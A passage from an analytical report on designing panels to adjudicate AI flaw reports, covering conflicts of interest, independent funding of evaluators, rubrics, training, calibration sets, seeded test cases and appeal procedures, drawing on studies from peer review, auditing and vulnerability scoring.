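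The time a panel saves by discussing only the reports its members disagree on depends on how accurate they are. If three members are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will need to discuss 27% of reports. If they are each right 70% of the time, they will need to discuss 63%. Members who all make the same mistake will agree on a wrong verdict and never discuss it, so the panel should also discuss a random sample of the reports on which it was unanimous.

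The note explaining each change of mind is untested, but grant reviews suggest why it would be useful. *NIH peer review* reports that among assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion, only 43% recorded matching changes in their scores for individual criteria. The rest may have yielded to the group or just not updated the form. None of these studies compares a private second vote with a public one.

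The case for keeping both the initial and final verdicts is stronger. Arbuzov and colleagues found a decline in ICLR's first-round ratings that does not appear in the final ratings, so anyone who had kept only the final ratings would have missed it.

A vendor could test the whole procedure by sending the same flaw reports to two panels. If the panels' final verdicts matched no more often than their initial majority verdicts, discussion would not have made the outcome more repeatable.

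## Conflicts of interest and independent adjudicators

Two panels can agree on every flaw report and still both be biased toward the vendor. At DEF CON, the adjudicators came from the model's developer and its partner, and in company bounty programs, company staff make the decision. How much this matters depends on how much a stake in the verdict sways competent judges who are trying to be fair. No published experiment appears to have measured this for AI flaws, but researchers in other fields have varied the judges' stake while keeping the cases the same.

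### Who gains from which verdict

| Party | What it stands to gain | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and its staff | Fewer fixes, payouts and bad headlines | Reject |
| Submitter paid per accepted flaw | The bounty | Accept |
| Outside evaluator who needs the vendor's access or its next contract | Continued goodwill | Reject |
| Researcher known for finding flaws | Reputation, publications and grants | Accept |
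| Rival vendor | A competitor's embarrassment | Accept, unless its own model does the same thing |

These biases are predicted from incentives, and some parties have mixed motives. A vendor's security team may have to explain itself later if it dismisses a real flaw, and Anthropic has publicly judged its own models' conduct misaligned. Submitters don't vote, but their bias affects which outputs they send.

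Outside evaluators are the hardest to classify as independent or conflicted. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it access and tokens (prepaid model use). A vendor could withdraw these after an unwelcome verdict. METR has still published an exercise that attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring, so relying on vendors doesn't necessarily keep an evaluator silent. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, relies on donations to protect its independence, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. This removes the vendor's leverage, but donors who give because they fear AI may prefer evaluators who find problems.

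### Experts who thought they had a side

The clearest evidence on whether experts favour the side that hires them comes from forensic psychology. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' risk from the same case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

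The gap between opposing sides' experts reached 0.85 standard deviations in some comparisons. It was generally larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires experts to judge things like remorse, than on one based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. If flaw panels behave the same way, allegiance will bias judgements of whether a behaviour matters more than judgements of whether it happened.

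A lean of that size would change many verdicts. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the threshold for accepting a flaw report is midway between the average scores of the two sides' experts. A single judge who leans towards the submitter will accept the report 66% of the time, and one who leans towards the vendor 34%. If five judges share the same lean and decide by majority, these figures become 79% and 21%. Adding judges doesn't remove a lean they share, so panels from opposite sides disagree more predictably as they get larger.

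This calculation uses the largest effect, and not every expert favoured the side they believed had hired them. Courtrooms are openly adversarial, whereas a vendor's adjudicators may see themselves as neutral. But Murrie and colleagues assigned experts to sides, whereas real lawyers can pick experts whose views already suit them, which would widen the gap. The study would be cheap to repeat with flaw reports, by telling half the adjudicators that the vendor had hired them and the other half that a users' group had.

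### Who picks and pays the judge

Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in 473 plants over two years. For half the plants, chosen at random, they assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

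Under the old system, in which plants chose and paid their own auditors, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The same auditors reported more honestly at plants under the new system than at plants still under the old one, so the arrangement itself affected their reporting. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

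The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The second measurement may have been essential, because an auditor who expects a check has a reason to be honest whoever pays. A flaw panel could copy that by having someone else rerun the model, although a rerun can check only factual questions, not whether a flaw matters. For example, if a vendor promises an error rate below 1% and its chosen testers keep finding 0.9%, a rerun would show whether their results are credible.

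Choosing the judge can bias the verdict even if every judge is honest. Suppose flaw adjudicators differ in general strictness and in personal opinion as much as Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS reviewers. A borderline report would have a 50% chance of being accepted by a randomly assigned judge. If the vendor could choose the strictest of five judges, that chance would fall to about 31%. With random assignment, some submitters will still get strict judges, but only by chance, so differences in strictness add noise rather than bias.

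The conflict of interest is worse if the vendor can discard a verdict and hire another judge. If a report is so borderline that each judge is equally likely to uphold or dismiss it, a vendor that can try three independent judges and keep the best result will get a dismissal seven times out of eight. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare today's AI evaluations with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank denied a top rating by one agency could go to another.

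Panel members with financial ties to a company can also lean in its favour when someone else appoints the panel. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined votes by nearly 1,400 advisers to the US drug regulator between 1997 and 2011. Advisers with ties only to the company whose product was under review had about a 63% chance of voting in its favour, compared with 52% for advisers without ties. The figure was 84% for those who sat on that company's advisory board and on no competitor's. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors did not lean in the company's favour.

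This evidence is weaker than an experiment, since companies may recruit advisers who already like their products. The result for mixed ties is also less reassuring for AI. Drug companies compete, so an adviser paid by several has little reason to favour one. But if every chatbot invents court cases, all the vendors benefit from a ruling that this is normal. An adjudicator who consults for several vendors could treat them equally and still favour the industry.

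### What outsiders don't know

People close to the vendor often have relevant knowledge, which a panel loses if it excludes them to avoid conflicts of interest. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied nearly 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. She treated reviewers as close to an applicant's field if they had cited the applicant's work. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so she compared applicants with the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them.

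Reviewers favoured applicants in their own area, but they were also better at telling strong applications in that area from weak ones, judged by the research that followed. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so excluding them from those applications could have made funding decisions worse.

The right balance between insiders and outsiders on a flaw panel depends on which mistakes matter most. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, 100 show genuine flaws. Unbiased outsiders judge 80% of each kind of report correctly. Insiders know the system better but lean towards rejection, so they accept 70% of the genuine flaws and only 2% of the other reports.

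| | Genuine flaws missed | Reports wrongly accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased outsiders | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Informed insiders who lean towards rejection | 30 | 18 | 48 |

The insiders make about a quarter as many mistakes. They are the better panel unless missing a genuine flaw is more than 16 times as bad as accepting a false one, as it could well be for a flaw that endangers lives. However, the insiders' bias harms users and submitters, who have no say in choosing them.

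Giving outsiders the insiders' information would be a better solution. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to see version records, test results, incident logs and safeguards, and to interview the developer's staff. At present, developers can limit what evaluators see and how long they have. An evaluator who sees only what the vendor chooses to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote from a Virginia study.

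One proposal would make "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a company can't pass an evaluation by withholding data. That works for an audit, where the company needs a pass. It would backfire on a flaw panel that treats unproven reports as rejected, because the vendor could then get a report rejected by withholding data. Such a panel needs a rule that counts missing data against the vendor when only the vendor holds them and they would have settled the question.

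Access can also compromise evaluators' independence. Transluce warns that it may do some evaluations under non-disclosure agreements that prevent it from following its usual disclosure policy. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access, which should narrow the knowledge gap but will bring evaluators closer to the people they judge. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest rotating evaluators to limit familiarity and capture. They also caution that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the assessment.

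### Hiding the names

Judges can't favour a party if they don't know who it is. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. The organisers gave each of 500 papers two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Among papers that the blinded reviewers had scored alike, the other reviewers were more likely to recommend those with a famous author (odds multiplied by 1.63), a top university (1.58) or a top company (2.10). If a paper had an even chance of a favourable recommendation, a famous author would raise that chance to 62% and a top company would raise it to 68%.

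An older and better-known demonstration is less convincing. *Publishing Without Journals* (Lorig, 2026) recounts how Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the prestigious affiliations with invented ones. Editors and reviewers didn't recognise nine of the articles, and the journals rejected eight of those nine. This result can't distinguish bias from unreliability, though Lorig treats it as evidence of both. Journals that rejected 80% of submissions at random would have a 44% chance of rejecting at least eight of nine, whatever the affiliations.

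The main evidence that an independent panel may change very little comes from clinical trials. In many trials, the doctors at each hospital decide whether a patient has had an event such as a heart attack, and a central committee then decides again from the records. A Cochrane review, *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016), compared the two in 47 trials with about 275,000 patients. On average, the choice of judge made no difference to the estimated effect of treatment (ratio of the two estimates 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

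The trials' designs explain much of this. In 35 of them, the hospital assessors didn't know which treatment a patient had received, so they couldn't favour one and the committee had little bias to remove. In another ten, the assessors knew the treatment, but the committee reviewed only the events they had identified, so it couldn't add any they had missed. Only two trials had both assessors who knew the treatment and a committee that looked for events independently. In those two, the estimates differed by about a quarter, although two trials are too few to rule out chance.

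In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors in 21 trials that had used both, and found a clearer effect. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's benefit, by 36% on average. Both reviews measure treatment effects rather than single verdicts, so two assessors could have disagreed about many patients without shifting the average.

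An independent flaw panel can't do much about bias in the selection of its cases. If vendor staff decide which reports reach the panel, the selection will reflect their biases. The appeal route that Cattell and colleagues propose avoids this, but only submitters with the time and confidence to appeal will use it.

To blind a panel to the vendor, a clerk outside the panel could remove names from the transcripts and the model card, rerun the prompts and pass on only the text. Panel members might still recognise a model from its style or a distinctive card. The organisers can test the blinding by asking members to guess the vendor, and it worked if their guesses are no better than chance. Judging how much a flaw matters may require knowing how many people use the product, but the clerk can supply a rough number without the name. Hiding the submitter's name would also stop a famous researcher's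 report from getting the advantage that famous authors had at WSDM.

### Why disclosure isn't enough

The easiest safeguard is to let judges with conflicts of interest serve as long as they disclose them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed how disclosure can backfire. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

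| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

After disclosure, the advisers inflated their advice by another $4. The estimators discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to make up for it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or because they feel that a warning makes it acceptable.

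Estimating the value of coins in a jar is very different from expert adjudication, where professional norms are stronger. Disclosure can also discourage conflicts from arising. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who had to disclose conflicts were more likely to avoid them when they had the choice. This favours asking candidates about conflicts before appointing them. Disclosing a conflict alongside a finished verdict is less useful, because readers have no obvious way to adjust a "no" for bias as they could a dollar estimate.

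Financial auditing requires more than disclosure of conflicts of interest. PCAOB's *ET Section 100*, part of the rules of the US board that oversees company auditors, states that any direct financial interest in a client impairs an auditor's independence.

### What the evaluator standard and the White House accord require

AI evaluators have adopted a similar rule. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues cite its guidance that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. According to Transluce, the standard also requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

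A ban on shareholders is clear and easy to check, but it doesn't cover an evaluator who owns no shares and needs the vendor's next contract. The evaluators also set the standard for themselves. Most speakers at the forum's launch, listed in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, came from evaluation groups such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce itself.

The White House agreement does less to make auditors independent, because the companies being audited hire them, as they did in the arrangement that produced the false readings in Gujarat. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's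 *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Illinois has a stricter law. From 2028, large developers there must undergo annual audits of catastrophic risk by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. The law's effect will depend largely on whether an auditor that collects a yearly fee from a developer counts as financially independent.

None of these rules was written for flaw reports, but auditors could easily end up judging such reports. Cattell and colleagues suggest that the expert panels already planned for AI audits could also adjudicate flaw reports, and they leave open who would appoint and pay the panels. This would save money and use people who already know the system, but it would create a new conflict of interest. If an auditor certifies that a hiring model is free of demographic bias and a user later reports that it discriminates, accepting the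 report would mean admitting that the audit missed something. An auditor should therefore not rule on reports about a system it has approved.

### Building an independent panel

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system similar to the Gujarat reforms. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators couldn't sell the company advice on fixing its problems. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, so their pay wouldn't encourage bias in either direction.

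Unlike in Gujarat, the proposal's administrator would match evaluators to the task and, where several qualify, use rotation or competitive selection. Matching helps ensure that evaluators have the right expertise, but it gives the administrator discretion that others may try to influence. A flaw panel could draw its members at random from a list of everyone competent to judge the report. If the list is long enough, this keeps most of the expertise and most of the protection from influence.

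A panel drawn at random from qualified evaluators may not be independent. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of such evaluators, who overlap heavily with AI companies' own staff and often share their social circles and ideas about risk. Random selection stops a vendor from choosing evaluators likely to rule in its favour, but it can't remove a view that nearly everyone in the pool holds. That requires people from outside the pool, such as lawyers to judge reports about legal advice.

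Whether pooled funding makes evaluators independent also depends on who controls the pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convening the founding members and providing the initial money. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole. If contributions were voluntary, members could leave after repeated harsh verdicts.

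Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, shows how far a company can limit its own power over its adjudicators. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and no one can end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. Meta therefore can't easily punish a member for a single ruling, but the board still depends on the company for further money.

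A government could compel payment, but its officials have interests too. Two federal proposals would have the Commerce Department or its AI standards centre license evaluators. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the licensing body is biased, it could pass that bias on to every panel it approves.

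Another option is to let each side nominate members, as parties often do in commercial arbitration. For example, the vendor and the submitter could each name two judges, with a neutral chair as the fifth member. If the nominees behave like the experts in Murrie and colleagues' study, their biases toward the side that nominated them will roughly cancel out. In the extreme case where nominees always vote for their own side, the chair alone would decide, so the panel would be unbiased but no more consistent than a single judge.

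## Whether rubrics, training and calibration sets help

Fairly selected judges can still be inconsistent. An organisation that wants more consistent verdicts can give its judges a written rubric, train them on worked cases, or include hidden test cases with known verdicts in their ordinary work. These methods address different causes of disagreement.

| Tool | Disagreement it can reduce | What it can't fix |
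|---|---|---|
| Written rubric | Judges hold reports to different standards | Judges don't read it, or the report lacks the facts it asks about |
| Training on worked cases | Judges don't know the rubric or misread it | Judges forget, or meet cases unlike the ones they practised on |
| Hidden test cases | Some judges are stricter or more careless than others | The people who set the answers made a mistake |

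A calibration set is a collection of cases with agreed verdicts. It supplies both the worked cases and the hidden ones used to test judges. The hidden cases reduce disagreement only if somebody acts on the results.

### A detailed rubric in software security

Security teams already have a detailed rubric for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers eight questions about a software vulnerability, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Each score falls into one of five bands, from "none" to "critical".

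Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience of the system to score four vulnerabilities each from written descriptions. The last column of this table shows how often two participants chosen at random would give the same answer, compared with 50% if they answered by tossing a coin.

| Question | Vulnerability | More common answer | Two assessors agree |
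|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over a network or locally? | Flaw in Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | 58% |
| Does the attack come over a network or locally? | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Locally, about 60% | 52% |
| Does a user have to take part? | Malicious link to a web page | Yes, 76% | 64% |
| Does a user have to take part? | Malicious code stored on a web page | Yes, 58% | 51% |
| Does the damage spread beyond the faulty component? | Five vulnerabilities | No, about 60% each time | 52% |

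Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced assessors had called troublesome, so agreement across CVSS as a whole is probably higher than this. But the vulnerabilities were common types, and most participants said they often scored similar ones at work.

In some cases the rubric had an answer that participants didn't know. The official examples say that visiting a page with stored malicious code counts as user involvement, yet 42% of participants answered that no user was involved. About 30% had never read the documentation, and only about a quarter used it while scoring. Those who did were more accurate, by about 0.4 standard deviations. People who look things up may also be more careful in general, so the documentation may not explain the whole difference. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Neither did the official training course, although only 11 participants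 had taken the one for the current version, which is too few for a fair test. A panel judging AI flaws could easily print the relevant rule beside each question on its form.

One participant studied the documents and examples for the CVSS question about whether damage spreads, called "scope", and discussed them with others, but still never fully understood it. The participant summed this up as "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Version 4.0 replaces the question with separate ones about harm to the vulnerable system and to other affected systems, as INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0* explains. It isn't clear whether this helped. Wunder's university, FAU, opened a new survey, *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024), but the group's summary, *Consistency of CVSS*, covers only version 3.1.

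A rubric also can't supply facts that the report leaves out. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined why different organisations score the same vulnerability differently. Many descriptions lacked the information needed to choose a score. Others covered two attacks, one harder to carry out than the other, and assessors could score the worst attack or blend the two. The paper concludes that two conflicting scores may both be correct. A flaw report with one appalling output and a hundred mildly bad ones would cause the same problem, unless the rubric specified whether to judge the worst output or all of them together.

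One solution is to set a default for missing information. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compares its scores with those from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 02/25/2026* (2026). For one vulnerability, HackerOne rated the loss of confidentiality low, but NVD rated it high because the description listed no limiting factors. Assuming the worst would make verdicts more consistent but also harsher.

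Judges can also decide on a verdict first and then fill in the rubric to produce it. One of Wunder's participants thought a minor weakness deserved a low score, and got one by "arbitrarily selecting" the answer that an attacker needs physical access. Judges could do the same just as easily with the DEF CON rubric.

### The same person nine months later

Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants rescored two vulnerabilities they had scored earlier, mixed with two new ones. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) were in a different severity band, and 68% of the participants changed at least one rating. There was little overall shift up or down, with 27 ratings rising and 24 falling.

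If two people shared the same standards but were each this inconsistent, they would still disagree about 43% of the time. Some disagreement between experts that looks like a difference in principles may therefore come from each expert's own inconsistency, possibly including some of the disagreement that remained among the psychiatrists after their calibration session.

The 43% probably overstates the problem in real work. Wunder and colleagues picked some of the repeated vulnerabilities because people had scored them inconsistently the first time, and a small change in score can push a vulnerability into another band. The participants were also unpaid volunteers working alone, whereas more than half of them said colleagues always or often review their scores at work.

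A flaw panel could easily measure how consistent each judge is by sending them a few of their own old cases with the names and surface details changed. If a judge often reverses their earlier verdicts, adding more judges to each report will probably help more than lengthening the rubric.

### What training trials have found

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested training on reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They planted nine major errors in each of three papers. After reviewing the first paper, some reviewers attended a full-day workshop, some received a self-study package and the rest had no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

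| | Workshop | Self-study | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.96 | 3.14 | 2.13 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 3.18 | 3.37 | 2.71 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 84% | 92% | 76% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found nearly one more error than untrained reviewers but still missed about two thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the gap had shrunk by about 40% and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple testing. Some difference may have remained, though, because Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* estimates it at 0.55 errors (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90), using averages that match the third paper. The same review covers ten trials of various kinds of training and concludes that training may do little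 or nothing for the quality of peer review.

The effect on recommendations lasted better. On the third paper, 91% of the self-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. All three papers deserved rejection, so this counts as an improvement. But because the trial included no sound papers, training that only made people harsher would have produced the same result.

Self-study would also have made the reviewers look more reliable. On the second paper, two randomly chosen reviewers would agree on whether to reject 64% of the time if they were untrained and 85% of the time if they were from the self-study group. A vendor that trained its panel only on bad flaw reports could likewise get faster rejections and higher agreement without improving anyone's judgement.

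Some errors are also much harder to spot than others. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the trial, found that more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted its biased randomisation. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the study's context. Worked cases for a flaw panel should include problems that depend on context, such as a shocking reply that is reasonable given an earlier instruction in the conversation.

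*Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) reports a far more encouraging result. The researchers randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about the nine-point scale used by the US National Institutes of Health. Those who watched it chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, and their intraclass correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.61. Experienced reviewers, who had sat on 19 panels on average, needed the video as much as beginners did.

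However, the professors scored four one-line descriptions rather than actual proposals. Sattler and colleagues had copied these descriptions, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, from the official definitions of the scores. The test came straight after the video, so it mainly shows that people can remember a scale for a few minutes. With only four items, the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap widely, and Cochrane rates this evidence on agreement as very uncertain. Sattler and colleagues call their result a probable best case. Still, it suggests that a panel should check whether its members know what the scores mean before looking for deeper causes of their disagreements.

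Telling judges how they have been scoring may not help much either. A randomised trial with real grant reviewers, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, found that reviewers given personal feedback reports agreed no more than those given a general report. The personal reports were simple, and Cochrane counts only 41 reviewers in the comparison, so better reports could still work.

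Practice may help more than advice. In *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026), 389 people recruited online scored vulnerabilities, some of them with software that highlighted important words. The software didn't consistently make them more accurate, although it could make them more confident. Participants got significantly better on later tasks, but they weren't security professionals, who would probably have less to learn.

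### Building a calibration set for AI flaws

The cases should come from real reports, because invented ones tend to be tidier. The 200 reports from DEF CON would be a good start. McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, to show submitters what a good report looks like. The same examples could train judges. Several cases should cover the panel's most common reason for rejection. One might contain a single invented court citation, another 50 from an unknown number of attempts, and a third a prompt that produces them nearly every time.

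The calibration set needs plenty of reports that don't show a flaw, or judges who accept everything will score well on it. It also needs borderline cases, because differences in strictness affect those verdicts most. Suppose one judge's threshold is stricter than the panel's usual one by half a standard deviation of the ordinary scatter in a judge's assessments. On a report at the usual threshold, this judge has a 31% chance of accepting, compared with 50% for a judge who uses the usual threshold. On a report two standard deviations above it, the chances are 93% and 98%.

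Next, several people have to set the verdicts. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* describes a two-day training in the German pension insurance system, where nineteen doctors learned to check medical reports. They reviewed two selected reports and compared their judgements with verdicts a panel of medical experts had set beforehand. Two cases can show people how to use a manual, but a flaw panel would need many more to cover the kinds of report it receives.

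The setters should work alone and answer each of the four questions in a flaw verdict separately before anyone discusses the case, because talking first will hide how much they differ. There should also be enough setters to distinguish real agreement from chance. If qualified people are evenly split on a case, three setters will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. With nine setters and a rule that at least eight must agree, an evenly split case will pass as settled only 4% of the time, while a case on which 90% of qualified people would agree will pass 77% of the time.

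Cases that fail this test should stay in the set, labelled as contested, with the votes and reasons attached. In training, they show judges where competent people differ. The hidden checks should not count any verdict on a contested case as wrong. The votes can still help detect leniency, because a judge who accepts nearly every report on which the setters split evenly is more lenient than the setters were.

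Verdicts also go out of date when a model card changes, as OLMo's did at DEF CON. Each case should therefore include the model version, the model card and the panel's rules as they stood when the setters voted, along with recorded outputs in case the vendor withdraws the model. When a new card changes the answer, the setters should vote again or retire the case. They should not replace the whole set at once, because if a judge then accepted fewer cases than before, no one could tell whether the cause was a harsher judge or the new cases. Keeping perhaps a third of the old cases each time makes it possible to compare a judge's verdicts on the same cases.

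Judges should never see the hidden cases during training. Submitters should not see them either, since an AI model could easily write reports that imitate the accepted ones.

### One judge and 40 hidden cases

*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes that journals measure what reviewers miss by giving them test manuscripts. A flaw panel could do the same by mixing cases from the calibration set into its ordinary queue.

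Suppose one judge receives 40 seeded cases over several months. The setters agreed that 20 showed flaws and 20 did not. The judge rejects 7 of the flaws and accepts 1 of the other reports. Strictness can be measured as wrong rejections minus wrong acceptances, as a share of all the cases:

$$\frac{7-1}{40} = 0.15$$

The judge accepted 14 reports where the setters accepted 20, which is a lean of 15 percentage points towards rejection. The judge's error rates were 0.35 on flaws and 0.05 on the rest, so the 95% margin of error is approximately

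$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{20(0.35)(0.65) + 20(0.05)(0.95)}}{40} \approx 0.115$$

The true lean could therefore be between about 4 and 26 points. This judge misses an estimated 35% of genuine flaws, but that figure is even less certain, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 57%.

An even-handed judge who made eight mistakes would split them at least this unevenly about 4% of the time, so a vendor that checked 25 such judges would expect one to look biased by chance. The most extreme result in a group is also usually larger than that judge's true lean. If the true leans of the panel's judges centre on zero with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best estimate for this judge is about 8 points, not 15.

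Forty seeded cases are enough evidence to talk with the judge, but not to dismiss the judge. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take about 210 cases. If one report in ten is seeded, the judge would have to review 2,100 reports, and the vendor would probably replace the model before then.

Seeded cases are better at measuring a whole panel. If five judges each rule on the same 40 cases, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, the margin of error for their average lean is about 5 points. It will be wider if they tend to get the same cases wrong. A lean also matters most when the whole panel shares it. Differences in strictness explained little of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians or NeurIPS reviewers, but a lean shared by a vendor's whole panel would affect every report it judged.

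### Whose values the set contains

The main objection to a calibration set is that judges learn to agree with the people who wrote it. If those people share a bias, every judge who trains on their cases will learn it. Agreement will rise and the judges will score well on the hidden tests, but all their verdicts could still be wrong.

Two security teams could each apply their own scoring system perfectly and still give an engineer opposite advice about what to fix. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several established systems for rating the same vulnerabilities. Kappa between CVSS and each of the others was within 0.01 of zero, so they agreed about as often as chance would predict. They disagreed partly because some systems rate how severe an attack would be and others rate how likely it is.

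A judge's match with the reference answers has the same limitation. In the February 2026 comparison, HackerOne apparently matched the database on 64 of 80 answers (80%), which put it in the middle of NVD's three levels. The top level requires 95%. The 80% measures agreement with the database, so if HackerOne's staff knew more about a vulnerability than the published description revealed, some of their 16 mismatched answers may have been better than the database's.

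The best reply is that without a calibration set, each judge still applies their own values, and a submitter can't know what those values are. Written cases with verdicts and reasons at least give outsiders something specific to dispute. This reply is convincing only if outsiders can see the cases. Hidden cases have to stay secret while in use, but the panel can publish them when it retires them, with the setters' votes and affiliations. Judges should also be able to challenge a verdict in the set, and the setters should reconsider it if the judge's reasons are good.

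A panel can check the calibration set for a bias towards strictness or leniency before anyone trains on it. A second group of setters, chosen by someone other than the vendor, could label the same 40 cases without seeing the first group's answers. Suppose the groups differ on six cases and the vendor's group is stricter every time. If neither group were stricter overall, all six differences would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The panel would then know which six cases to label as contested, and that the vendor's setters probably apply a stricter standard. The comparison can't show which standard is right, and it won't detect assumptions that both groups share.

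## Appeals and second panels

Even well-trained judges will get some verdicts wrong. An appeal sends a report to a second panel, but whether this improves the outcome depends on who may appeal, what the second panel knows about the first verdict and whether it can consider new evidence.

### Who may appeal

The earlier panel of five judges, each right 70% of the time, errs on 16.3% of reports, so it accepts 83.7% of genuine flaws and 16.3% of non-flaws. If only submitters can appeal, all of them do so when they lose, and an equally accurate, independent panel makes the final decision, then a genuine flaw fails only when both panels reject it. About 97% of genuine flaws (1 − 0.163²) are therefore accepted. Non-flaws also get a second chance, so about 30% of them (1 − 0.837²) are accepted too.

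If only vendors can appeal, both panels must judge a flaw genuine for the report to stand. About 70% of genuine flaws and 3% of non-flaws will pass both panels. Alternatively, two panels could judge every report, and a third could decide the cases on which they disagree. The table assumes, as before, that 100 of 1,000 reports show genuine flaws.

| Procedure | Genuine flaws accepted | Non-flaws accepted | Flaws missed | Reports wrongly accepted | Hearings |
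|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 84% | 16% | 16 | 147 | 1,000 |
| Only submitters appeal | 97% | 30% | 3 | 270 | 1,770 |
| Only vendors appeal | 70% | 3% | 30 | 24 | 1,230 |
| Third panel for split cases | 93% | 7% | 7 | 64 | 2,273 |

Letting submitters appeal leads to the acceptance of 14 genuine flaws that would otherwise be missed, but it also adds 123 wrong acceptances. Appeals are therefore worthwhile only if missing a genuine flaw is more than nine times as bad as accepting a false one. A third panel reduces both kinds of mistake. It is the best of these procedures if missing a genuine flaw is between about 2 and 46 times as bad as accepting a false one, but it more than doubles the number of hearings.

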